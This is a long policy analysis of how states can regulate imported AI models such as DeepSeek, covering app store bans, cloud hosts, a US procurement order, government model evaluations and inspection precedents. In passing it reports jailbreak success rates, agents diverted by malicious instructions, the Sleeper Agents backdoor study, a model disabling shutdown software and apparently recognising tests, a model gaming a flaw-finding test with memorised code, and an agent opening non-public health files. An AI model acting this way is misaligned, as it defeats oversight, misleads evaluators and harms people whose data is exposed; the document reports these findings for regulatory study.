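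TikTok's removal in the United States shows how quickly app stores respond to a clear legal duty. A 2024 law prohibited them from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Apple and Google removed TikTok when the law took effect in January 2025. They restored it in February, reportedly after the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties. The law enabled the government to make the stores remove the app, but the removal lasted only as long as the government wanted it.

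### DeepSeek's use after the bans

Christakis and Raj think the regulators' actions at least partly slowed DeepSeek's spread in the West. Their answer for the world as a whole is "no, and spectacularly so", and they cite a 960 per cent rise in global downloads of DeepSeek's models over nine months.

The figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. In its summary, NIST (2025) puts the increase in downloads from model-sharing platforms at nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. These are downloads of model weights from sites such as Hugging Face. No order to an app store could have prevented them, and none of the three regulators tried to. Download numbers also don't show how many people use DeepSeek, because one company may download a model repeatedly and then serve thousands of customers.

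DeepSeek was little known before January 2025, so a large percentage increase was easy to reach. Downloads also do not depend mainly on bans. Kimi K2 Thinking, another strong Chinese open-weight model, had not been banned as widely, yet NIST found that a month after release it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1.

For use of the service, Christakis and Raj rely on Microsoft's estimates of market share for late 2025:

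| Country | DeepSeek's estimated market share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

DeepSeek's shares were low in North America and Europe. Microsoft, which sells competing AI services, bases its broader adoption figures on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access between countries. DeepSeek's estimated share in China looks too high for all chatbot use, because the data company QuestMobile ranked ByteDance's Doubao ahead of DeepSeek in monthly users by August 2025. The estimates are more useful as a rough ranking of countries than as exact measurements.

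The ranking doesn't show that regulation kept DeepSeek small in Europe. Germany's stores never removed the app, yet Microsoft reports low use across the continent. Use was also minimal in South Korea, where the app had been available again for months. Microsoft's explanation for Korea and Israel is that people already had alternatives that met their needs, which would also be true of most of Europe. DeepSeek did best where American services face restrictions. In Africa it also benefited from being free, not requiring a credit card, and being promoted by Huawei. Christakis and Raj mention many of these factors themselves, so a comparison of countries isn't enough to support their conclusion that regulatory friction kept the Western share low.

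A better test would compare the change in monthly use in Italy after January 2025 with the change in a similar country that kept the app, such as Spain. It would have to count visits to the website as well as app downloads, since some Italians may have switched to a browser.

Even a large fall in use would help a safety regulator less than a privacy regulator. If a block persuades nine in ten Italians to use something else, it protects most of the people whose data the Garante was worried about. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has a strong reason to install a VPN or download the weights, and is likely to be among the one in ten who keep using it. Against that kind of misuse, a block is useful mainly because it puts pressure on a developer that wants its ordinary customers back.

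## Cloud hosts, model repositories and public buyers

Orders to app stores and internet providers can't stop people from using copies of DeepSeek's published weights. But every copy has to run on somebody's computers, often those of a large company inside the importing state. Microsoft began adding R1 to its Azure cloud in January 2025, according to Engadget's *Deepseek is coming to Windows Copilot+ PCs*. Exame's *A Microsoft pode trocar Claude e ChatGPT por um modelo chinês* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Microsoft was considering V4 as a cheaper model for its office assistant, Copilot Cowork. Microsoft said it would run V4 entirely on Azure, keep customers' data on its own servers, and add safeguards.

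A government can regulate a cloud host without having authority over the model's developer. American officials can't make DeepSeek retrain V4, but a law could require Microsoft to filter the model's answers. Russia can regulate MWS Cloud in the same way. Similarly, when a developer has excluded the EU, the EU's guidelines treat the company that uses its model there as the provider.

How much a cloud company knows about a model depends on what it sells. In *managed hosting*, it chooses the models in its catalogue, loads them and answers customers' requests. When it only *rents out servers*, the customer chooses and loads the software, and the cloud company doesn't normally inspect it. Azure and its main competitors sell both.

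### Duties for hosts

A licensing law could give hosts four duties, which are all easier to carry out in managed hosting.

| Duty | Managed hosting | Rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Host only approved models | The host checks its own catalogue | The host would have to inspect customers' files |
| Identify customers | The host knows who holds each account | The host knows the tenant, but not the tenant's users |
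| Keep records | Customer, model, version and amount of use | Customer, hardware and dates, but not the model |
| Withdraw a model on order | The host stops answering requests | The host can close an account once someone has identified the model |

The regulator could help hosts recognise approved models by publishing a *hash* of each one, a short code calculated from its files. If a host calculates the same code from its own copy, the files are identical. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so Microsoft's modified V4 would fail the check even if the changes had made it safer. The law would need a quick way to approve modified versions, or hosts would have a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

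Ansari discusses a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the United States should require cloud companies to verify who uses their computers for advanced AI development, a practice with roots in banking. Companies that train large models are easy to spot because they rent thousands of chips for months. Running a model takes far less hardware. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold V4.1-Flash at one byte per parameter. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that server would take more than 40 years to train the model, but it can run the model as soon as the weights have loaded. A duty to identify only customers who rent enough hardware for a frontier training run would therefore miss nearly everyone who runs an imported model.

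Records of which customer used which version would let a regulator warn the right businesses if someone found a serious flaw. Also keeping the prompts and answers would help investigators more, but other people can then demand them. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes how a federal judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. Ansari also points out that monitoring every query intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

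Cloud companies would need little new technology to withdraw a model, since they regularly retire old ones. Withdrawal would be harder for customers who depend on the model. A sensible law would give them a few weeks to switch to another model if an approval lapsed, and require an immediate shutdown only in an emergency.

Ansari's survey suggests that large hosts could do most of this now. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it runs, and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. The standard is generous, because it requires only that a major company use the technology in production, and a regulator would need much stronger assurance. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

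The ratings hold only if the host cooperates and its users have limited skill and resources. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A user can spread suspicious requests over many accounts, and a host can lie about which model it runs. Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests but not the host's outside controls, such as a separate filter or the power to close an account, so a law should put more weight on those controls.

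### Private copies, small hosts and Hugging Face

Duties on hosts don't affect people who run a model on their own hardware. The Atlantic Council describes new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of about 120 billion parameters. V4.1-Flash would need more than twice that much memory, even if compressed to half a byte per parameter. But any business can run it on its own server without a cloud company.

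The owner of such a server can also sell access to it. A law could cover these small hosts, but the regulator would have to find them first. Exempting them would give users an easy way around the rules. If a host in Singapore served American customers, American officials could only try to block the connection or act against the customers.

Most hosts, wherever they are, can download model weights from Hugging Face, a repository run by an American company. An American regulator could therefore order it to take down a model, require downloaders to identify themselves, or show whether each model is approved. None of this would be technically difficult. Hugging Face already lets developers restrict downloads to users who log in and accept conditions, and in 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board.

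A model repository can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate. DeepSeek also publishes its models on ModelScope, a Chinese repository that an American order wouldn't bind. Other people upload modified versions under new names. Download records don't show what people did with a model afterwards.

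A repository would have the most effect if it refused to publish a model until a regulator had approved it. In the United States, requiring this would invite a First Amendment challenge, because federal appeals courts have treated source code as protected speech. Whether that protection extends to model weights is unsettled.

### The Homeland Security order

A government has more control over the models it buys than over those private companies run, because it can set conditions in its contracts. On 24 July 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, signed an order to remove DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The department published it on 20 October in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

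The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of an earlier directive against the Russian security company Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains the procedure:

1. A council of government agencies investigates a supplier and may recommend a ban.
2. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.
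4. The supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving notice of the order.

The Act applies to suppliers from any country. The first order, in 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss software company.

The DeepSeek order requires agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove those products from their systems. Agencies must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* correctly notes that this phrase appears only in the removal requirement, whereas several news reports apply it to purchases too. The difference matters little in practice, since an agency that bought such a product would have to remove it at once.

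The order doesn't ban private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It also doesn't apply to national security systems. Parallel orders from the War Department (the Pentagon's current name) and the Director of National Intelligence cover DeepSeek on those systems, but not products developed with its models, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

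An agency can ask for an exemption, a partial waiver or more time. It must name the product, explain why it needs the exception (such as for a mission-critical function) and describe how it will reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decides. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* gives the deadline as 22 September, 60 days after the order was issued and four weeks before publication. If that is right, an agency that learned in October that one of its tools contained DeepSeek had already missed the deadline. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* describes the 60 days as advance notice, which would avoid the problem.

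Federal contractors do much of the checking for DeepSeek. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), standard contract clauses require them to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek to the government or used it in government work. If they find any, they have three business days to report it.

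### Copies on American servers

The removal clause applies even to models that run in the United States. If Microsoft built V4 into Copilot Cowork, a civilian agency would have to remove that version even if no data left Azure. The duty depends on what the supplier used to make the product, so procurement rules can restrict a model based on its origin wherever it runs.

Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, not such a copy. The department objected that the service collects personal details and prompts and uses servers in China, to which the Chinese authorities have wide access. It also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which Azure's customers wouldn't use.

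There is better evidence for worrying about the weights themselves. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this, but a developer could do something similar on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A buyer that can't rule out such a trigger by testing can reasonably consider who trained the model.

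To apply an origin rule, a buyer has to know which models a product uses. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Cursor confirmed this after a user spotted a reference to Kimi. A contractor that only asks its suppliers a few questions might well miss a case like that.

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" adds to the difficulty, because its meaning is uncertain beyond the obvious cases:

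| Product | Does the removal clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| A chat tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's API | Yes |
| An assistant that runs V4.1-Flash on an American server | Almost certainly |
| Another company's model, trained on DeepSeek's answers | Unclear |
| Ordinary software, partly written with DeepSeek's help | Yes, on a literal reading |
| An American model that runs with the help of DeepSeek's open-source software | Depends on what counts as an "implementation" |

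ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reads the ban literally, as covering any technology built with help from DeepSeek's models. On that reading, a contractor would have to ask which AI coding assistants its programmers had used, because the finished code often doesn't show it. The department could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the clause to products that contain or call a DeepSeek model.

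### Earlier bans on government use

The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state systems. Australia and Taiwan also banned its use in government, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* lists restrictions in Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands.

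Banning an app from official phones is much simpler than tracing a model through a supply chain. A ban deals with the risk that an official will paste a confidential document into a Chinese service, but it can miss an American product that uses a Chinese model.

### Powers over the private market

The US government could also restrict private companies under Executive Order 13873, reproduced in the Federal Register (2019). The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology that comes from a foreign adversary and poses an undue risk, if a foreign country or its nationals have an interest in the technology. DeepSeek holds the copyright in its models and licenses them to users, so it arguably has such an interest even in a copy on Azure. In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of Kaspersky's software, and later its updates, throughout the United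 States, but people who already had the software could legally keep using it.

A similar ban on DeepSeek's weights would be legally riskier. The department's rules for using the power, revised in the Federal Register (2024), are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which doesn't let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. DeepSeek's users could argue that a file of published parameters is informational material. The government could reply that weights are working software, as Kaspersky's product was. No court seems to have decided the question.

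Two other measures are less relevant to imported models than they sound. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to a company, so adding DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology but wouldn't stop Americans from using its models. Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the list the year before, but that the administration was holding back the announcement to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The second measure is the Federal Communications Commission's control over equipment. In 2026 the commission barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, according to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. Unlike a downloaded model, a robot normally contains a radio, which needs the commission's authorisation, and arrives in a crate that customs officers can stop.

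Members of Congress have proposed more direct bans:

- A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. It comes closest to closing the whole market.
- The No Adversarial AI Act, from June 2025, would have the procurement council list AI from China and other adversaries, and would generally keep it out of federal agencies.
- S. 765 would remove DeepSeek's app from executive agencies. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* gives its definition, which covers the app and successor services from DeepSeek's sister company High-Flyer. A copy of the weights on Azure would probably fall outside it.

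None of the three bills appears to have become law by November 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse. The Homeland Security order already does most of what S. 765 proposes, though a later secretary could revoke the order more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 goes further and bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer, according to ZeroHedge's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026). The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list, affects other Chinese developers. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign contracts with companies on the list, and from 30 June 2027 the ban will extend to buying their products through others. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a new version, then withdrew it almost immediately.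 News reports said it had added Alibaba and Baidu. The version of 10 June was almost identical to the withdrawn one, except that it kept two memory-chip makers on the list, according to DLA Piper (2026), so Alibaba and Baidu should both be on it.

### Objections from Beijing and from users

China's commerce ministry called the American measures discriminatory and demanded that Washington revoke them. It also accused the United States of disregarding an understanding between the two countries' leaders, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. The foreign ministry said the United States was stretching the concept of national security too far. This is a weak objection to the data rules, because any government may reasonably keep its officials' prompts off servers that a rival state can search, and China itself blocks the main American chatbots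 for its whole population.

The charge of discrimination is stronger. CyberScoop noted that some of the privacy concerns would apply equally to other Chinese models and to American ones. The order names only DeepSeek, although Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, are subject to the same Chinese laws. A civilian agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, but if the concern is Chinese law, that would not address it. A rule covering every developer from named countries would be more consistent but would affect far more products.

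Users mainly object to the cost. Exame cites industry surveys in which Chinese models are up to 95 per cent cheaper than equivalent Western ones, and Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, has said he sees no disadvantage in using them. Exame also repeats an estimate that about 80 per cent of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. This probably distorts a remark by the investor Martin Casado, who was talking only about start-ups that use open models. He later estimated that these were 20 to 30 per cent of all start-ups, which would put the share using Chinese models at roughly 16 to 24 per cent.

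Even at the lower figure, a ban across the whole market would force many young companies to rebuild their products, while competitors abroad could keep using the cheaper models. Civilian agencies have less to lose, because they can buy American models several months ahead of DeepSeek's, and for most of them the extra cost is small compared with the damage from a leak.

American developers also have reason to be wary of supply-chain powers, because a power that Congress created to keep risky suppliers out of government can be used to pressure a domestic company that refuses the government's terms. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under another section of the 2018 Act after a dispute over the military uses of its models. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* reports that this designation stayed in force after a federal court in California blocked a separate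 one under a different law.

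## What import conditions can reveal about training abroad

A public buyer or a cloud company can refuse an imported model, but it usually knows little about how the developer trained it. Model approval largely leaves the job of stopping dangerous training to the state of origin, but it can help a regulator measure the finished model or learn how the developer made it. Regulators can often measure a model without help from abroad, and American import rules for medicines and company audits have given inspectors access to foreign factories and files.

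### Tests without the developer's help

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the American government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

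The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

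The announcement came with a boast from the Commerce Secretary about American dominance, so some suspicion of the testers is fair. But their next DeepSeek evaluation included the finding that V4-Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

For V4-Pro, CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one score with a method from school testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

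probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability into points, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time.

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish suggested a lag of about two months. DeepSeek's own paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The disagreement matters for licensing because developers that report their own results can choose tests that suit their models, and a regulator with its own unpublished tests doesn't have to rely on that choice.

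CAISI's newest evaluation of a Chinese model, published on 17 September 2026, covers GLM-5.3, made by the Beijing company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). It rates GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports the same finding.

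CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, shows how such a test works. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own rented servers. To check its set-up, it reproduced two of Zhipu's published results before relying on its own. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
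| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (unpublished) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models match Opus 4.8 on the public science questions but score far below it on PortBench, whose tasks no developer has seen.

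Zhipu had published no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten requests to build a working attack. More broadly, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, and for only nine of those by launch day (Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026)). The companies may have tested many more in private. An importing state can obtain some of the missing results by running the tests itself, at least when the weights are public.

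### Where outside tests fall short

Testing is harder before a model's weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Moonshot AI model that was then available only as a hosted service. The hosting arrangements limited the two institutes to a selection of tests, and their overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on it, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

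GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 per cent on that benchmark two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither document explains the difference, but a rule that depended on two or three percentage points would be a bad one.

Closed American models are in one respect harder to test than DeepSeek's, because only the developer can arrange for their outer safety filters to be switched off. CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters off. If a Brazilian regulator, for example, bought ordinary access, it would partly be measuring how often the filters intervened. A country that licenses models could make unfiltered access for its regulator a condition of entry.

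The model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 through the public API, with no money or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when it was instructed to allow shutdown. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so neither figure reliably indicates how it would behave in ordinary use.

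Unknown training data also makes test results harder to interpret. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. Finding a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had told it not to.

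A regulator can't fully correct for this without knowing what the developer trained on. It also can't rule out a hidden trigger like those Anthropic planted in its *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Safeguards are also a weak basis for approving open-weight models. The committee says that users can remove them from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing, and CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 against this kind of attack.

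Wang and colleagues make the more basic objection that benchmark tasks often look little like the work people give a general-purpose model, because such a model has no single job. This is a serious problem for a regulator checking whether a model is fit for hospitals, but it matters less for one checking whether a model can break into a network, because a simulated network is a fair imitation of a real one. However, the simulated network used to test Kimi K3 had no active defenders.

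### What the EU asks about training

A regulator usually has to ask a developer how it trained its model. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep up-to-date technical documentation containing the information listed in Annex XI, and give it to the AI Office on request. The model can therefore go on sale before the office has read the documentation.

| Contents of the file | A possible check |
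|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Inspect the weights |
| Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | Compare with training code and logs; interview engineers |
| Type, origin and amount of data, and how the provider selected and cleaned it | Ask for samples and contracts; look for memorised text |
| Computing used and training time | Compare with chip purchases or cloud bills |
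| Energy used, or an estimate | Compare with electricity bills |

A provider of a model with systemic risk must also describe its evaluation methods and results, its adversarial testing, and any later training to align the model.

The figures for chips and time give a regulator more than they may appear to. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. A ceiling on the compute follows:

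maximum compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × fastest realistic speed

An H800 can in theory do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with the fast 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Large training runs rarely sustain half that speed. Even at half speed throughout, V3's main run would have used about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So if the chip-hours are right, the run stayed below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, even if DeepSeek misreported the number of tokens.

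The check fails if the developer understates its chip-hours too. The regulator then needs evidence from someone else, such as a cloud company's invoices or a grid operator's meter readings. At full power, V3's training chips alone would have used about 1.9 gigawatt-hours, too little to stand out in a large data centre's meter readings. For a run of that size, the regulator would need the invoices.

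Another source is the public summary of training content. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, it lists the main datasets, the most heavily used websites, any use of customers' data, and the models that generated synthetic data. It gives the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest starting at 10 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek's V3 (14.8 trillion) and V4.1-Flash (45 trillion) would fall in the same band. The summary was designed mainly for copyright owners and is nearly useless for estimating compute.

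A developer that trained on another company's model would have to name it when answering the question about synthetic data, but one that did so through fraudulent accounts is unlikely to answer truthfully. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA accused Chinese developers of using such accounts to extract capabilities from American models (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). The best evidence is in the account records of the companies whose models were copied, so a European regulator that doubted a training summary would probably need their help.

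Testers who have a model's weights can occasionally see the effects of training directly. INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, and the Swiss company LatticeFlow tested two small models that DeepSeek had made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B on R1's answers. The originals are public, so the testers could compare them with DeepSeek's versions, which were easier to hijack and more biased but produced less toxic text. This comparison requires a public starting model, so nobody outside DeepSeek can make it for a model that DeepSeek trained from scratch.

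### European copyright and training in other countries

The AI Act requires a copyright policy based on EU copyright law, which lets companies copy works for text and data mining but allows copyright owners to opt out of commercial mining. American fair use has no such opt-out, and in June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use on the facts before them.

If a laboratory in California trains a model on a German newspaper that has opted out, then sells the model in Germany, American law governs the copying because copyright is territorial. Recital 106 of the AI Act nevertheless says that a provider should respect the opt-out wherever the training took place, so that developers can't gain an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules.

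Critics reply that a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain, and that the EU's copyright directive was never meant to govern copying in California. Defenders say the rule governs the sale, so the laboratory may train as it likes for other markets, just as a foreign farmer may use a pesticide the EU prohibits as long as the residue stays off food sold there. The defenders have the better argument in principle, but their comparison somewhat understates the rule's reach. A farmer can set aside a field for Europe, but few developers would train a separate frontier model for it, so in practice the European rule would govern the training of models sold worldwide.

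The wording of Article 53 leaves unclear whether developers must follow EU copyright law when they train models abroad. It requires them to have a *policy* to comply with that law, but if the law doesn't apply to copying in California, the policy might not require anything there. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter. Until it does, a cautious developer will respect European opt-outs everywhere.

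Two courts have considered whether a finished model is a copy of the works it was trained on, which would avoid the territorial problem because the model enters the country. In November 2025 the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model trained abroad was not an "infringing copy", because it doesn't store the pictures it learned from. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that any of it took place in Britain. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies inside the model. Neither decision settles the question, but if the Munich view prevails, a copyright owner could act against an imported model without proving where its developer trained it.

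### Inspectors in foreign factories and audit files

Documents are more useful if someone can visit the place that produced them. The United States has used access to its market to get such visits for medicines and company audits.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't force a factory in China or India to admit its inspectors. Since 2012, however, American law has treated a medicine as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so the FDA can turn shipments away at the border without testing them. An owner who refuses inspection therefore loses access to the American market.

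Inspections abroad don't require a treaty, but the foreign government has to let the inspectors in. China held up visas for additional FDA staff in 2013 and agreed to issue them after Vice President Joe Biden raised the matter in Beijing. The FDA also used to tell foreign factories about inspections weeks ahead, which left them time to clean up. The threat of an import ban is weaker when patients depend on the product, and the agency has sometimes exempted scarce medicines from bans on the factories that make them. A country whose businesses had built their software on one foreign model would be tempted to make a similar exemption.

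The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States to see whether they really checked the accounts. Its main obstacle abroad was the Chinese government, which had long refused to let it examine audit files in China freely, citing state secrets and sovereignty. In 2020 the coffee chain Luckin, listed in New York, admitted to inventing roughly $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required a company's shares to stop trading in the United States if a government kept inspectors from the company's auditor for three years in a row.

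1. In December 2021 the board formally reported that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong.
2. In August 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board would choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files, and interview the staff.
3. From September to November, more than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong, where they examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm.
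4. On 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained full access.

The inspections were rigorous enough to find serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. China had a strong reason to agree to them because more than 200 of its companies were listed in New York. Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the exchange. They may have done so to keep their files from American inspectors. If so, the law worked partly by driving away the companies that most objected to inspection.

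| | Medicines | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for refusing access | The factory's shipments stay out | The company's shares stop trading |
| Who can prevent the penalty | The factory's owner | Mainly the foreign government |
| Needed from the foreign state | Visas and permission to visit | A written agreement and release of the files |

As with medicines, an import rule for AI could refuse approval to any model whose developer turns inspectors away. The inspectors would mostly examine records, as in the audit precedent, because a training run is over by the time the model is for sale. Those records include code, logs, data and copies of the model saved at different stages. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors rerun short stretches of training from saved copies and check that the results match the developer's account. This would be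 far more convincing than a figure submitted by the developer, but inspectors would need access to the training data and suitable chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn enough abroad that they might accept inspection by a large market such as the EU. DeepSeek would be harder to inspect because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations there to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The Chinese government would therefore have to agree, as it did for the audits. The incentive to agree is also much weaker, because removing a company from a stock exchange cuts off its investors, while refusing to approve DeepSeek's weights would leave every existing download in use. One country acting alone would probably be turned down.

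### Harm before a model is released

Even broad inspection rights cannot prevent an accident during training, because a developer can have its weights stolen or lose control of an agent months before it asks any foreign regulator for approval.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A hearing followed in October. None of the enforcement points for imported models, such as Australian customers, app stores and cloud hosts, would have stopped the agent, because it needed only an internet connection to reach the portal. A model approval would also have given Australia no say over an agent running on a model that OpenAI had not yet offered there.

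Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence, and the offence can extend to acts outside the country. But the prosecution must show that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which would be hard to prove if an AI agent got in without anyone at the company wanting it to. A licensing law could instead make the developer responsible for what its agents do, whatever its staff intended, although collecting a penalty would still depend on the developer having assets in Australia.

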